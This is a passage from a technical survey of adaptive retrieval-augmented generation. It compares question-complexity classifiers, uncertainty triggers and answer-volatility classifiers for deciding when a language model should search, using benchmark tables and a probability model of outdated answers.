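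The closest recent evidence, from Zeng (2025), concerns RAG systems in general. *Worse than Zero-shot?* introduced a fact-checking set in which the retrieved evidence may support a claim, mislead the reader or be irrelevant. Every RAG system tested did worse than the same model without retrieved text, and human annotators consistently did better than the systems. Self-RAG's gain on PubHealth came from a collection that nobody had filled with misleading evidence, so it is weak evidence that the support token would prevent such losses.

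## Adaptive-RAG and the rival rule of asking how sure the model is

Self-RAG requires retraining the language model, whereas *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) leaves the model unchanged and puts a small classifier in front of it. The classifier predicts how complex the question is and chooses no retrieval, one retrieval or several. Rival systems let the model draft an answer first and retrieve only if the model's own probabilities indicate uncertainty.

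### How Adaptive-RAG labels questions

The model answers the simplest questions, such as "Paris is the capital of what?", from memory. For questions that need one document, the system searches once. The most complex questions need several facts in sequence. In one test question, the system has to name the child of the Italian navigator who, sailing for the English, explored the eastern coast of the continent where César Gaytan was born. It has to find that Gaytan was born in Mexico, that John Cabot explored the North American coast, and that Cabot had a son called Sebastian. After each search, the model writes a line of reasoning and bases the next query on it.

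No dataset labelled questions by the amount of retrieval they needed, so Jeong and colleagues generated labels automatically:

1. Run all three strategies on a sample of questions, and label each question with the simplest strategy that answers it correctly.
2. If all three fail, use the source dataset. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD mostly ask for facts found in a single document, so their questions get "one retrieval". HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue combine facts, so theirs get "several".

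If the model fails from memory but succeeds with either one search or several, the label is "one retrieval". The sample was 400 questions from each dataset, and the classifier was T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters.

### Accuracy, cost and the perfect classifier

Jeong and colleagues tested the system on 500 other questions from each dataset. They counted a response as correct if it contained the expected answer. Times are relative to retrieving once with the same model. FLAN-T5-XL is a small open model with 3 billion parameters.

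| System | GPT-3.5: correct | Retrievals | Time | FLAN-T5-XL: correct | Retrievals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.3% | 0 | 0.71 | 16.0% | 0 | 0.11 |
| Retrieve once | 45.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 38.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Popularity threshold | 45.3% | 0.50 | 0.86 | 26.7% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.0% | 1.03 | 1.46 | 42.1% | 2.17 | 3.60 |
| Retrieve repeatedly | 49.7% | 2.81 | 3.33 | 43.7% | 4.69 | 8.81 |
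| Adaptive-RAG, perfect classifier | 58.6% | 0.50 | 1.03 | 49.9% | 1.28 | 2.11 |

With GPT-3.5, Adaptive-RAG scored within a point of retrieving repeatedly for every question and took less than half the time. A perfect classifier would have added almost 10 points and halved the number of retrievals. It would also have beaten every fixed strategy by a wide margin, because extra documents sometimes make the model get a question wrong when it already knows the answer. For example, one question was which famous corporate logo changed to a flat sans serif font in its first major change since 1999. The popularity threshold triggered a search, the retrieved text partly concerned Microsoft, and GPT-3.5 answered "Microsoft". Adaptive-RAG had the model answer from memory and got the correct answer, "Google".

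The actual classifier matched the labels on only 54.5% of questions in the FLAN-T5-XL test, and most of its errors caused unnecessary searching. It did worst on questions the model could answer from memory, recognising 31% of them and sending 47% to one retrieval and 22% to several. It made the opposite mistake less often, skipping retrieval for 10% of the questions that needed it once and 3% of those that needed it several times.

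A larger classifier would probably not help much, since one with 60 million parameters was already right 53.5% of the time. The choice of training labels matters more. Training only on the dataset labels cut the classifier's accuracy to 40.0%. Training only on the measured outcomes raised it to 60.3% but made the final answers worse, perhaps because questions that all three strategies got wrong then had no label.

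### A simple question can have a changing answer

Complexity predicts how much reading a question needs, but not whether the model's stored answer is out of date. A complexity classifier may well have the model answer "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" from memory, because the question needs only one fact about a very well-known office. That answer will be wrong if the office has changed hands since training. The question about Cabot's son gets several searches, even though its answer will never change.

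The labels can even train the classifier to favor whichever retrieval setting produces an outdated answer. Suppose the answer key dates from 2018 and names Theresa May, and the model's knowledge is equally old. The closed-book answer matches the key, so the question gets the label "no retrieval", and the classifier learns that similar questions need no search. If a newer model gives the current name, its answer counts as wrong. The question then gets the label "one retrieval" only if a search finds an old document and the model answers "Theresa May" from it.

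Outdated answer keys affect few labels. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, classed about 10% of Natural Questions as time-sensitive and found outdated answers for 24% of those, or roughly one question in 40 overall. But a classifier could learn about changing answers only from the time-sensitive questions, where about a quarter of the keys are outdated.

### Predicting the type of question on RAGRouter-Bench

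Recent work suggests that a much simpler program than T5-Large can sort questions well. *RAGRouter-Bench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 7,727 questions about Wikipedia articles, literature, law and medicine. Each has one of three labels: factual (53%), reasoning across documents (17%) or summarisation (30%). Bansal and Agarwal (2026), in *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG*, trained five standard classifiers to predict the label from three descriptions of the question:

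- the words and word pairs it contains, with more weight on distinctive ones (a method called TF-IDF);
- an embedding of 384 numbers from MiniLM, a small language model;
- 23 hand-made features, such as length, the question word, and whether the wording refers to time or causes.

The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each label and then averages the three scores equally. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that always predicts "factual" scores 0.231.

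| Classifier | Words | Embedding | Hand-made features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.918 | 0.864 | 0.763 |
| Support vector machine | 0.928 | 0.897 | 0.774 |
| Random forest | 0.914 | 0.784 | 0.752 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.855 | 0.775 | 0.762 |
| Neural network | 0.923 | 0.896 | 0.788 |

The best combination, a support vector machine with the words as input, classified 93.2% of questions correctly. Its macro-F1 ranged from 0.803 on medicine to 0.967 on law. Words such as "summarize" and "compare" seem to indicate the question type.

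This is far above Adaptive-RAG's 54.5%, but Bansal and Agarwal's classifiers had an easier target. They predicted the type of question, whereas most of Adaptive-RAG's labels recorded which strategy had worked. Recognising that a question asks for a summary does not establish which retrieval method would produce the best summary. According to Bansal and Agarwal, the benchmark's main finding is that the best method depends on the documents as well as the question.

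The study's estimate of savings has the same weakness. It assumes that factual questions need basic retrieval, reasoning questions need a hybrid method that uses more tokens, and summaries need repeated retrieval. It then adds up published figures for token use, without running any of these systems. By this estimate, the best classifier saved 28.1% of tokens compared with always retrieving repeatedly. Sending every question to basic retrieval would have saved 60%, but the estimate does not account for how that would affect the answers. None of the three question types goes to the model's memory, so the study does not test the choice between memory and retrieved text.

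### Retrieving when the model is unsure

A question classifier has to guess what the language model knows. The rival rule looks for signs of doubt in the model's own output. FLARE, a system from 2023, checks the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote. If any falls below a threshold θ, that is, if

min p(token) < θ,

FLARE retrieves documents and has the model rewrite the text from there, then continues to the next doubtful token.

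Suppose a model drafts "The railway station at Dombås opened in 1913", giving most of the tokens a probability near 0.99 but the year only 0.30. With the threshold θ at 0.8, the year triggers a search. A low probability can also mean that the model was choosing between two equally good wordings. A later system, DRAGIN, reduces such false alarms by ignoring common words like "the".

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, asked whether purpose-built systems such as these improve on ordinary measures of uncertainty. They compared 27 measures with eight systems, including Adaptive-RAG, FLARE and DRAGIN, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of the six datasets that Jeong and colleagues had used. Most of the better measures fall into two groups. Some use token probabilities. *Mean entropy*, for example, averages

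H = −Σ p log p

over the tokens of an answer, where the sum runs over the candidates for each token. H is large when the model spreads its probability over many candidates. Others sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. *Lexical similarity* does this by comparing their wording.

For each measure, a small classifier learned from training questions how to turn the score into a decision to retrieve or not. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of retrievals per question in brackets:

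| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Adaptive-RAG | FLARE | Lexical similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.6 (0.98) | 45.0 (2.07) | 51.2 (0.58) |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 28.6 (0.97) | 23.8 (2.08) | 31.8 (0.96) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 62.8 (0.54) | 64.8 (1.39) | 64.6 (0.22) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 45.4 (2.64) | 42.4 (2.85) | 37.6 (0.97) |
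| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 (2.34) | 37.2 (4.07) | 41.0 (0.95) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 14.0 (3.63) | 9.0 (3.10) | 10.0 (1.00) |

On the three datasets of simpler questions, lexical similarity beat Adaptive-RAG by 2 to 3 points, and it avoided many retrievals on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. In the same set-up, Marina and colleagues' page-view classifier was 1.4 points less accurate than lexical similarity on Natural Questions and searched much more often. FLARE did worse than always retrieving on four of the six datasets, although it searched more often on all six.

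Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the results on complex questions as comparable, but repeated retrieval scored higher on all three datasets. The gap was widest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the best uncertainty measure reached 38.4%, 7 points behind Adaptive-RAG. The uncertainty systems could search only once, so however well they decided whether to search, they could not retrieve a fact that takes a second search to find.

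The comparison probably makes the uncertainty measures look better than they are, for two reasons. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried several classifiers for each measure and reported the best one. They also seem to count all the sampled answers used for lexical similarity as a single model call, since the calls reported for that measure equal one draft plus one for each retrieval. Sampling several drafts takes more computation than writing one. Mean entropy needs only one draft, and it scored 49.8% on Natural Questions with 0.88 retrievals.

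They also measured how well each system could tell which questions the model would answer correctly without retrieval. They used AUC, the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong as more doubtful than a randomly chosen one it gets right, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Adaptive-RAG | FLARE | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
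| SQuAD | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

Adaptive-RAG's classifier was close to guessing on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. It did better on complex questions, which is unsurprising because the wording of a question with several parts makes it look hard. Mean entropy was more consistent, but at 0.62 on Natural Questions it was still a weak signal. Even the most accurate of these systems fell about 10 points short of a perfect router on that dataset.

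To test transfer, Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained systems on one dataset to decide when to retrieve, then applied them to each of the others. Accuracy usually fell by less than 4% in relative terms. The systems' ability to recognise which questions the model could answer without retrieval declined more, and they tended to retrieve more often. The extra retrieval may have kept accuracy from falling further, because on most of these datasets retrieving unnecessarily does less harm than failing to retrieve when needed.

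### Decide Then Retrieve

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, state the condition under which a search is worthwhile. Let P_param be the chance that the model answers correctly from memory, P_ret the chance that the retriever finds correct passages, and P_gen the chance that the model then uses them correctly. If bad passages always lead to a wrong answer, the system should retrieve when

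P_ret × P_gen > P_param.

With P_ret = 0.8 and P_gen = 0.9, retrieval succeeds 72% of the time. It is worth using for an obscure question the model would get right 20% of the time without it, but not for one the model would get right 90% of the time.

The system can't observe P_param, so it uses the model's uncertainty as a guide. The model first answers without documents, and the system calculates

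u = −(1/T) Σ log p(token),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. It retrieves if u exceeds a threshold, and needs no trained classifier. In the Dombås example, nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.30 give u of about 0.13. The thresholds that Chen and colleagues tested were 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. A value of 0.001 corresponds to an average token probability of about 99.9%, so the model has to be almost certain to avoid a search.

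The system also changes the retrieval step that follows the decision. It searches once with the question and once with a passage that the model writes from memory, and takes five documents from each search. It then ranks the documents by how well they match both the question and the passage, measured as cos(θ₁ + θ₂), where θ₁ is the angle between the document's embedding and the question's, and θ₂ is the angle between the document's embedding and the passage's. The model reads the top three.

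Chen and colleagues ran tests on five datasets with two sizes of Qwen2.5. The figures are average percentages of answers that exactly matched the key, with the threshold at 0.001:

| System | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 22.8 | 31.9 |
| Always retrieve, ordinary search | 35.8 | 38.8 |
| Uncertainty trigger, ordinary search | 36.0 | 39.6 |
| Always retrieve, double search | 37.8 | 39.8 |
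| Uncertainty trigger, double search | 37.9 | 40.3 |

For the smaller model, nearly all the gain came from the double search. The trigger added only 0.2 points to ordinary search and less than 0.1 to double search, and the full system still retrieved for 92% of questions. The larger model had more useful knowledge of its own, so the trigger helped it more. On TriviaQA, with the threshold at 0.01, the larger model retrieved for 54% of questions and scored 67.2%, compared with 64.3% when it always used ordinary search.

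Asking a model directly whether it needs documents gave very different results depending on its size. Qwen2.5-7B requested them for 0.1% of questions, although it badly needed them. Qwen2.5-72B requested them for 51%, and its answers then scored 38.5%, 0.3 points below its score when it always retrieved. On average, asking directly avoided more searches than any of the three uncertainty thresholds, but it was less accurate than all of them.

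Like a fixed popularity threshold, the trigger does not respond to planted documents, which lower P_ret but leave u unchanged.

### A model can be sure of an outdated answer

Uncertainty measures how confident a model is in an answer, and a model can remain confident in an answer that became false after training. Suppose a model learned the British prime minister's name from thousands of articles and gives each token of the name a probability of 0.9995. Then u is 0.0005, below even the strictest of Chen and colleagues' thresholds, so the system does not search. If the prime minister has since resigned, the true value of P_param is zero, and using that value in the inequality instead of the uncertainty-based estimate would trigger a search.

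Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 3,511 questions about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company, and put them to six open models with training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. Elbadry and colleagues call this *stale recall* and distinguish it from naming someone who never held the post.

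On average, the models were less certain of stale answers than of correct ones. Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about facts that had not changed, 1.99 for stale answers and 2.93 for invented ones. But the ranges overlapped heavily. Flagging answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the stale ones, and the models were more confident in 31% of stale answers than in the median correct answer. On questions about years after a model's cutoff, various confidence measures identified changed facts at close to chance, with average AUCs between 0.49 and 0.57.

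Part of the explanation is that a model recalls an outdated name in much the same way as a current one. Elbadry and colleagues did find a usable signal in the models' internal activations. A simple classifier trained on activations for changed and unchanged facts reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.95. The models can't have learned about events after their training, so the classifier may be detecting traces of rival names for the same post. The classifier needs access to a model's activations and must be trained separately for each model. The largest model in the study had only 9 billion parameters.

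The double search in Decide Then Retrieve could make an outdated memory harder to correct even when the system does search. The passage the model writes from memory would name the former prime minister, and the ranking would favour documents close to that passage, including old ones that give the same name. Chen and colleagues did not test for this.

One remedy is to adjust the model's confidence according to the kind of fact in question. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained models to predict how long a fact will remain true. Discarding answers about short-lived facts brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy on questions asked after facts had changed.

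## Classifiers that predict whether an answer will change

Popularity, complexity and confidence all fail when a question is about a well-known subject and its answer has changed since the model was trained. Several research groups have therefore trained classifiers to recognise such questions from their wording. These classifiers provide the half of the routing rule that deals with volatile questions.

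### Unified Active Retrieval

The system closest to the full rule comes from Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Unified Active Retrieval (UAR) applies four tests to each request, in a fixed order:

1. Does the user ask for a search? If so, retrieve.
2. Does the request need facts? If not, answer without retrieving.
3. Does the answer change over time? If so, retrieve.
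4. Does the model know the answer? If so, answer from memory. If not, retrieve.

"Write a rap about staying positive" stops at the second test, and "Who is the CEO of Google?" stops at the third. "What is the capital of France?" passes all four, so the model answers from memory. A question about the year the station at Dombås opened probably fails the last test and triggers a search. The order matters because the system checks the model's knowledge only after ruling out a changing answer, so it would still search for a prime minister's name even if the model were certain of an outdated one.

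The last test serves the same purpose as the popularity threshold, but it depends on what the particular model has learned rather than on page views. When UAR relies on the model's memory, it skips retrieval, which keeps out planted text unless the user has asked for a search.

Each test is a single layer of weights applied to the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes internally after reading the request. The language model itself, Llama-2-chat, stays unchanged. It has to process the request anyway, so the four tests add almost no computation. Cheng and colleagues trained them on these examples:

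| Test | Examples labelled "yes" | Examples labelled "no" |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a search | Requests with an added phrase such as "Retrieve information first" | Similar requests without the phrase |
| Facts needed | Questions from TAQA and TriviaQA | Instructions from Self-RAG's training data that GPT-4 had marked as needing no retrieval |
| Answer changes | Questions from TAQA, a set of time-sensitive questions | An equal number of questions from TriviaQA |
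| Model knows the answer | TriviaQA questions that the model got right ten times out of ten | All other TriviaQA questions |

To measure whether systems retrieve at the right time, Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark with 8,000 requests for each test, half of which need retrieval. Guessing therefore scores 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions with the 7-billion-parameter model:

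| Test | FLARE | Self-RAG | UAR, all four tests in order | The relevant test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for a search | 62.0 | 64.3 | 91.9 | 98.3 |
| Facts needed | 56.8 | 72.8 | 90.4 | 99.7 |
| Answer changes | 53.7 | 47.5 | 86.7 | 99.4 |
| Model knows the answer | 53.6 | 56.0 | 72.3 | 72.6 |

FLARE and Self-RAG performed close to chance on questions with changing answers, even though Cheng and colleagues chose FLARE's threshold on the same benchmark. UAR's weakest part is its test of whether the model knows the answer. Errors in this test also lower UAR's scores elsewhere, because they trigger searches for stable questions that the model could answer.

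The 99.4% score for recognising changing answers is less impressive than it looks, because the "yes" examples came from TAQA and the "no" examples from TriviaQA in both training and the benchmark. A classifier could score well by learning to tell the two datasets apart, for instance by their phrasing, without learning which facts change.

Cheng and colleagues also evaluated the 7B model's answers. FreshQA is a set of 600 questions that its developers keep up to date, but only those with changing answers are included here. WebQuestions contains factual questions, DROP tests reading comprehension, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

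| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | UAR | Share of questions with retrieval under UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAQA | 16.4 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 99.7% |
| FreshQA | 35.6 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 78.5% |
| TriviaQA | 62.2 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 50.1% |
| WebQuestions | 59.8 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 25.0% |
| DROP | 57.7 | 49.6 | 52.6 | 49.7% |
| GSM8K | 26.9 | 23.7 | 26.9 | 0.1% |
| Average | 43.1 | 49.2 | 50.5 | |

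On average, UAR scored just over a point higher than always retrieving, with far fewer searches. FreshQA is a better test than TAQA of whether UAR detects questions whose answers change, because UAR was trained on TAQA but not on FreshQA. UAR searched for almost every TAQA question. On FreshQA, it answered 21.5% of the questions from the model's memory, which was often out of date, and scored almost 6 points lower than always retrieving. The 13B version answered 26.7% of the FreshQA questions from memory.

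### EverGreenQA and the EG-E5 classifier

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, built EverGreenQA to test the ability to predict whether an answer will change. The dataset contains 4,757 questions, most of them from people using an AI chat assistant. Trained linguists labelled each question as evergreen (stable) or mutable and wrote its answer. In most fields, they treated a fact as established if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years. Under this convention, "What is the total area of Europe?" is evergreen and "Which country has the longest railway?" is mutable.

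GPT-4.1 translated the questions from Russian into English, and then into French, German, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese. Reviewers who checked a sample of 100 questions found only two small errors, both in Chinese. Since most of the users' questions were volatile, Pletenev and colleagues added 1,449 questions generated by GPT-4.1 to balance the set. They describe all of these as stable in the main text, but as a mixture of stable and volatile in an appendix. If the main text is right, a classifier could label some questions correctly just by recognising GPT-4.1's style.

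They trained their classifier, EG-E5, on 3,487 of the questions and tested it on the other 1,270. It is a version of E5-Large, a multilingual model that turns text into embeddings and is far smaller than the chatbots in the comparison. The chatbots' prompts included ten labelled examples. The scores are weighted F1, which is like macro-F1 except that each label counts in proportion to its frequency.

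| Classifier | Weighted F1, average over seven languages |
|---|---|
| EG-E5 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, prompted | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.807 |
| Random guessing | 0.637 |
| UAR's classifier | 0.490 |
| Phi-3 medium 128k, prompted | 0.366 |
| Classifier trained on MuLan | 0.340 |

EG-E5 scored between 0.897 and 0.913 in every language. It leads the best prompted models by only about 0.03, and some of that may come from training on questions that the same linguists had labelled. On FreshQA, which other people labelled, it scored 0.848. That score is also slightly inflated, because Pletenev and colleagues used FreshQA to choose among candidate models.

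UAR's classifier scored below the random baseline, even though its seven language scores average about 0.61 rather than the printed 0.490. It also scored higher in Arabic and Chinese (0.71 in both) than in English (0.50), which is odd for a classifier trained on English questions. Pletenev and colleagues blame the assumption that every TriviaQA question is stable. But they estimate that only 6% of TriviaQA is volatile, so wrong labels can explain little of the drop from 99.4%. More probably, the classifier had learned to distinguish between two datasets, which didn't help it on a third.

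The last row of the table shows a similar failure. *MuLan* (2024) classed about 246,000 Wikidata facts by their relation, so every fact about sister cities counts as unchanging, even though cities acquire new ones. More usefully, the dataset suggests that volatile questions are often about obscure (long-tail) subjects. Subjects of changing facts had articles in 65 language editions of Wikipedia on average, compared with 87 for subjects of unchanging facts with one answer and 103 for those with several, though the spread within each group was wide.

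### Which questions EG-E5 gets wrong

EG-E5 labelled stable questions as volatile about twice as often as it labelled volatile questions as stable. Superlatives caused errors in both directions. For example, the classifier labelled "What is the oldest currency?" as volatile and "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as stable. It also labelled the area of Liechtenstein as volatile and the number of books by Stephen King as stable, although he is still writing.

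Some errors occur because the question lacks information the classifier needs. Facts about a person's career usually stop changing when the person dies, so the correct label can depend on whether the person is still alive. It can also depend on today's date. EG-E5 labelled "Who was recognized as the best actor in 2024?" as volatile, although the answer was settled once the awards were over. A few of the human labels are debatable. The linguists classed the year of the last eruption of Vesuvius as stable, but the year of the last solar eclipse as volatile.

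If the classifier labels a volatile question stable, the user may get an outdated answer. If it labels a stable question volatile, the system searches unnecessarily and lets any planted document override a correct answer the model would otherwise have given. EG-E5 makes the second error more often, which is safer for keeping answers current but more dangerous when someone is poisoning the collection.

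A model also doesn't necessarily know an answer just because the answer is stable. Pletenev and colleagues used EG-E5's output to predict which questions Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly, on the six datasets from the earlier comparisons. Alone, it had AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52, about the same as guessing, although it did better on AUPRC, a measure that concentrates on one of the two outcomes. Adding it to mean entropy raised the AUC on SQuAD from 0.56 to 0.70. But Moskvoretskii's group had reported 0.74 for mean entropy alone in a very similar set-up, so the gain may partly reflect a weak baseline. These results support UAR's design, which tests separately for changing answers and for the model's knowledge.

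### Uncertainty, volatility and the decision to search

Elbadry and colleagues found uncertainty a poor guide to outdated answers. Pletenev and colleagues measured how closely uncertainty correlates with volatility itself, using 200 stable and 200 volatile questions and 11 open models. They measured uncertainty by mean entropy and by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer. Of the 22 correlations between uncertainty and volatility, 21 were between 0.20 and 0.35, and the other was 0.17. Even a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation.

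Pletenev and colleagues then put the same 400 questions to GPT-4o through its website and recorded when it searched. Volatility was the best predictor of its decisions, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 for the human labels and EG-E5's predictions, while no measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.36. However, the uncertainty figures appear to come from the open models, so the experiment does not show how much GPT-4o's own uncertainty mattered. The correlation with volatility could come from written instructions, training or both.

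More recent chatbots differ so much in how often they search that no single rule can describe them. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The volatility of the prompts cannot explain this spread, since every model received the same ones.

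Amani and colleagues also swapped instructions between OpenAI models, using system prompts that other people had extracted and published. OpenAI's o4-mini ran searches for 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat ran searches for 140 under its own instructions and 169 under o4-mini's. The instructions had some influence, but most of the difference came from the models.

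Searching more often did not reliably improve the answers. For the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, an automated grader scored the factuality of its answers out of 5, with search on and with it off. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's score from 2.81 to 3.50 but lowered Claude's from 3.41 to 3.29. All four models scored higher on the prompts where they had not searched, so their decisions to rely on memory seem mostly sound.

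### Outdated answer keys

Volatile questions also distort the benchmarks that researchers use to compare memory with retrieval. In Natural Questions, the answer key for the city hosting the next Winter Olympics was Beijing. Pletenev and colleagues gave Milan as the correct answer in 2025, but that is now outdated too, since those Games took place in February 2026. They found similar cases in much newer datasets, including an outdated answer about a mayor in MuSiQue, from 2022.

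Jiang and colleagues measured the problem by searching the web for current answers in July 2025. The last column multiplies the other two:

| Dataset | Time-sensitive questions | Share of those with outdated answers | Share of the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
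| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

These figures are probably somewhat high. Human reviewers accepted 89.5% of the 105 retrieved answers they checked, and a wrong retrieved answer would usually make a correct answer key look outdated. The number of time-sensitive questions also depends on the classifier. Jiang and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-14B three times for each question and took the majority label. On 150 questions labelled by people, this method found every time-sensitive one and was 90% accurate overall. EG-E5 classed 18% of Natural Questions and 6% of TriviaQA as volatile, roughly two to three times the shares Jiang and colleagues found. The two groups used different samples, but the difference fits EG-E5's tendency to label stable questions as volatile.

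On the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions, 24% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were current but counted as wrong under the outdated answer key. Old passages make the problem worse. BoolQ supplies a passage with every yes-or-no question. Jiang and colleagues found that, without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with present-day facts more often than with the key, by 2.7 percentage points, but with the passages it agreed with the key more often, by 12.2 points. A test that pairs an old key with an old copy of Wikipedia therefore tends to overstate the value of retrieval on volatile questions.

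### RecencyQA and rates of change

Labelling answers only "stable" or "volatile" puts a share price and a head of government in the same class, although share prices change by the minute and heads of government every few years. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) uses twelve labels instead of two. Its dataset, RecencyQA, classes 4,031 questions by the expected time until the answer next changes, from "an hour" through days, weeks, months and years to "never".

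RecencyQA also records whether the answer to a question changes at a steady rate. The chief executive of Twitter changes every few years, regardless of when the question is asked. The leader of the Olympic medal table may change several times a day during the Games and not at all between them. The dataset has 2,910 questions with a steady rate, which Piryani and colleagues call stationary, and 1,121 whose rate depends on events.

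The questions came from three existing datasets and from Llama 3.3 70B. Llama also classified each question 13 times, and the most common class became the label. Three other models then voted on whether the rate of change was fixed. If Llama's classifications varied, Piryani and colleagues labelled the question event-dependent, even if the other models voted that the rate was fixed. This rule is questionable because the classifications could also vary when the rate is hard for Llama to judge. Some of the 1,121 questions may be hard to classify but unrelated to events.

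Six graduate students checked 240 questions, with three students on each. Their majority choice matched the dataset's class for 76% of questions and came within one class for 81%. They agreed with 78% of the labels for fixed or event-dependent rates. These figures roughly limit how precisely the dataset can measure a classifier.

Models found the task difficult. Given only the question, the best of six open models, Gemma 3 27B with a few examples in its prompt, chose the right class 52% of the time and came within one class 79% of the time. Piryani and colleagues then added a note of about 22 words describing the situation when the question was asked. They call this note the context, but it is background that Llama wrote for the purpose and not retrieved text. The table shows the accuracy of the two strongest models at choosing the class, again with examples in the prompt:

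| Model and type of question | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, fixed rate | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, event-dependent | 41.5% | 49.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, fixed rate | 58.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, event-dependent | 34.5% | 41.8% |

The notes helped most on questions where the rate depended on events. They also raised accuracy on fixed-rate questions in 13 of 18 cases (six models, each with three styles of prompt), usually by a small amount. Piryani and colleagues, who report these figures, nevertheless write that the notes often harmed predictions for fixed-rate questions.

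In a harder test, Gemma classified the same event-dependent question with two different notes, each calling for a different class. It was right 46.7% of the time with one note and 45.1% with the other, but right with both only 14.8% of the time. If the two results were independent, it would have been right with both about 21% of the time. A model that tends to give the same class whatever the note contains would produce this pattern. A router that relies on these classes may therefore fail to adjust when an event makes a normally stable subject change quickly.

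### From a rate of change to a probability

A router needs an estimate of how likely the model's memory is to be out of date, which depends on how long ago the model's training text ended. Zhang and Choi's system lowers its confidence in a remembered answer if the time since training exceeds the fact's predicted duration. Their best classifier predicted durations to within three years for 65% of the facts tested. But this rule treats a fact with a predicted duration of four years as equally safe after one month and after three years.

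A probability avoids this. Suppose changes come at a constant rate, with an average time T between them, and let a be the model's age, measured from the end of its training text. Divide a into n short intervals. The chance of a change in each is about a/(nT), so the chance of no change in any of them is

(1 − a/(nT))ⁿ,

which approaches exp(−a/T) as the intervals get shorter. The chance that the answer has changed since training is therefore

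P(stale) = 1 − exp(−a/T).

For a model that is one year old:

- A fact that changes every 50 years on average has a 2% chance of being stale, since 1 − exp(−0.02) = 0.020.
- A fact that changes every 4 years has a 22% chance, since 1 − exp(−0.25) = 0.221.
- A fact that changes every month is almost certainly stale, since 1 − exp(−12) is above 0.9999.

Other ages give very different results for the same facts:

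| Average time between changes | Model aged 1 month | Model aged 1 year | Model aged 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| 4 years | 2% | 22% | 53% |
| 1 month | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The right route depends on the model's age as well as on the question. If a head of government changes every four years, there is about a 2% chance that the answer has changed since a one-month-old model was trained. The risk is the same for a one-year-old model asked about a fact that changes twice a century. A fixed label of "volatile" or "stable" therefore cannot be correct for both new and old models.

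The inequality from *Decide Then Retrieve* can use this probability to decide when to retrieve. In the earlier example, retrieval gave the right answer 72% of the time. Suppose the model had a 90% chance of knowing the answer when its training ended. Its chance of being right now is roughly 0.9 × exp(−a/T), which falls below 0.72 once a exceeds 0.223 × T. The system should therefore switch from memory to retrieval about 11 months after training ended for a fact that changes every four years, 11 years after for one that changes every 50 years, and a week after for one that changes every month. If planted documents made retrieval less reliable, each switch should come later.

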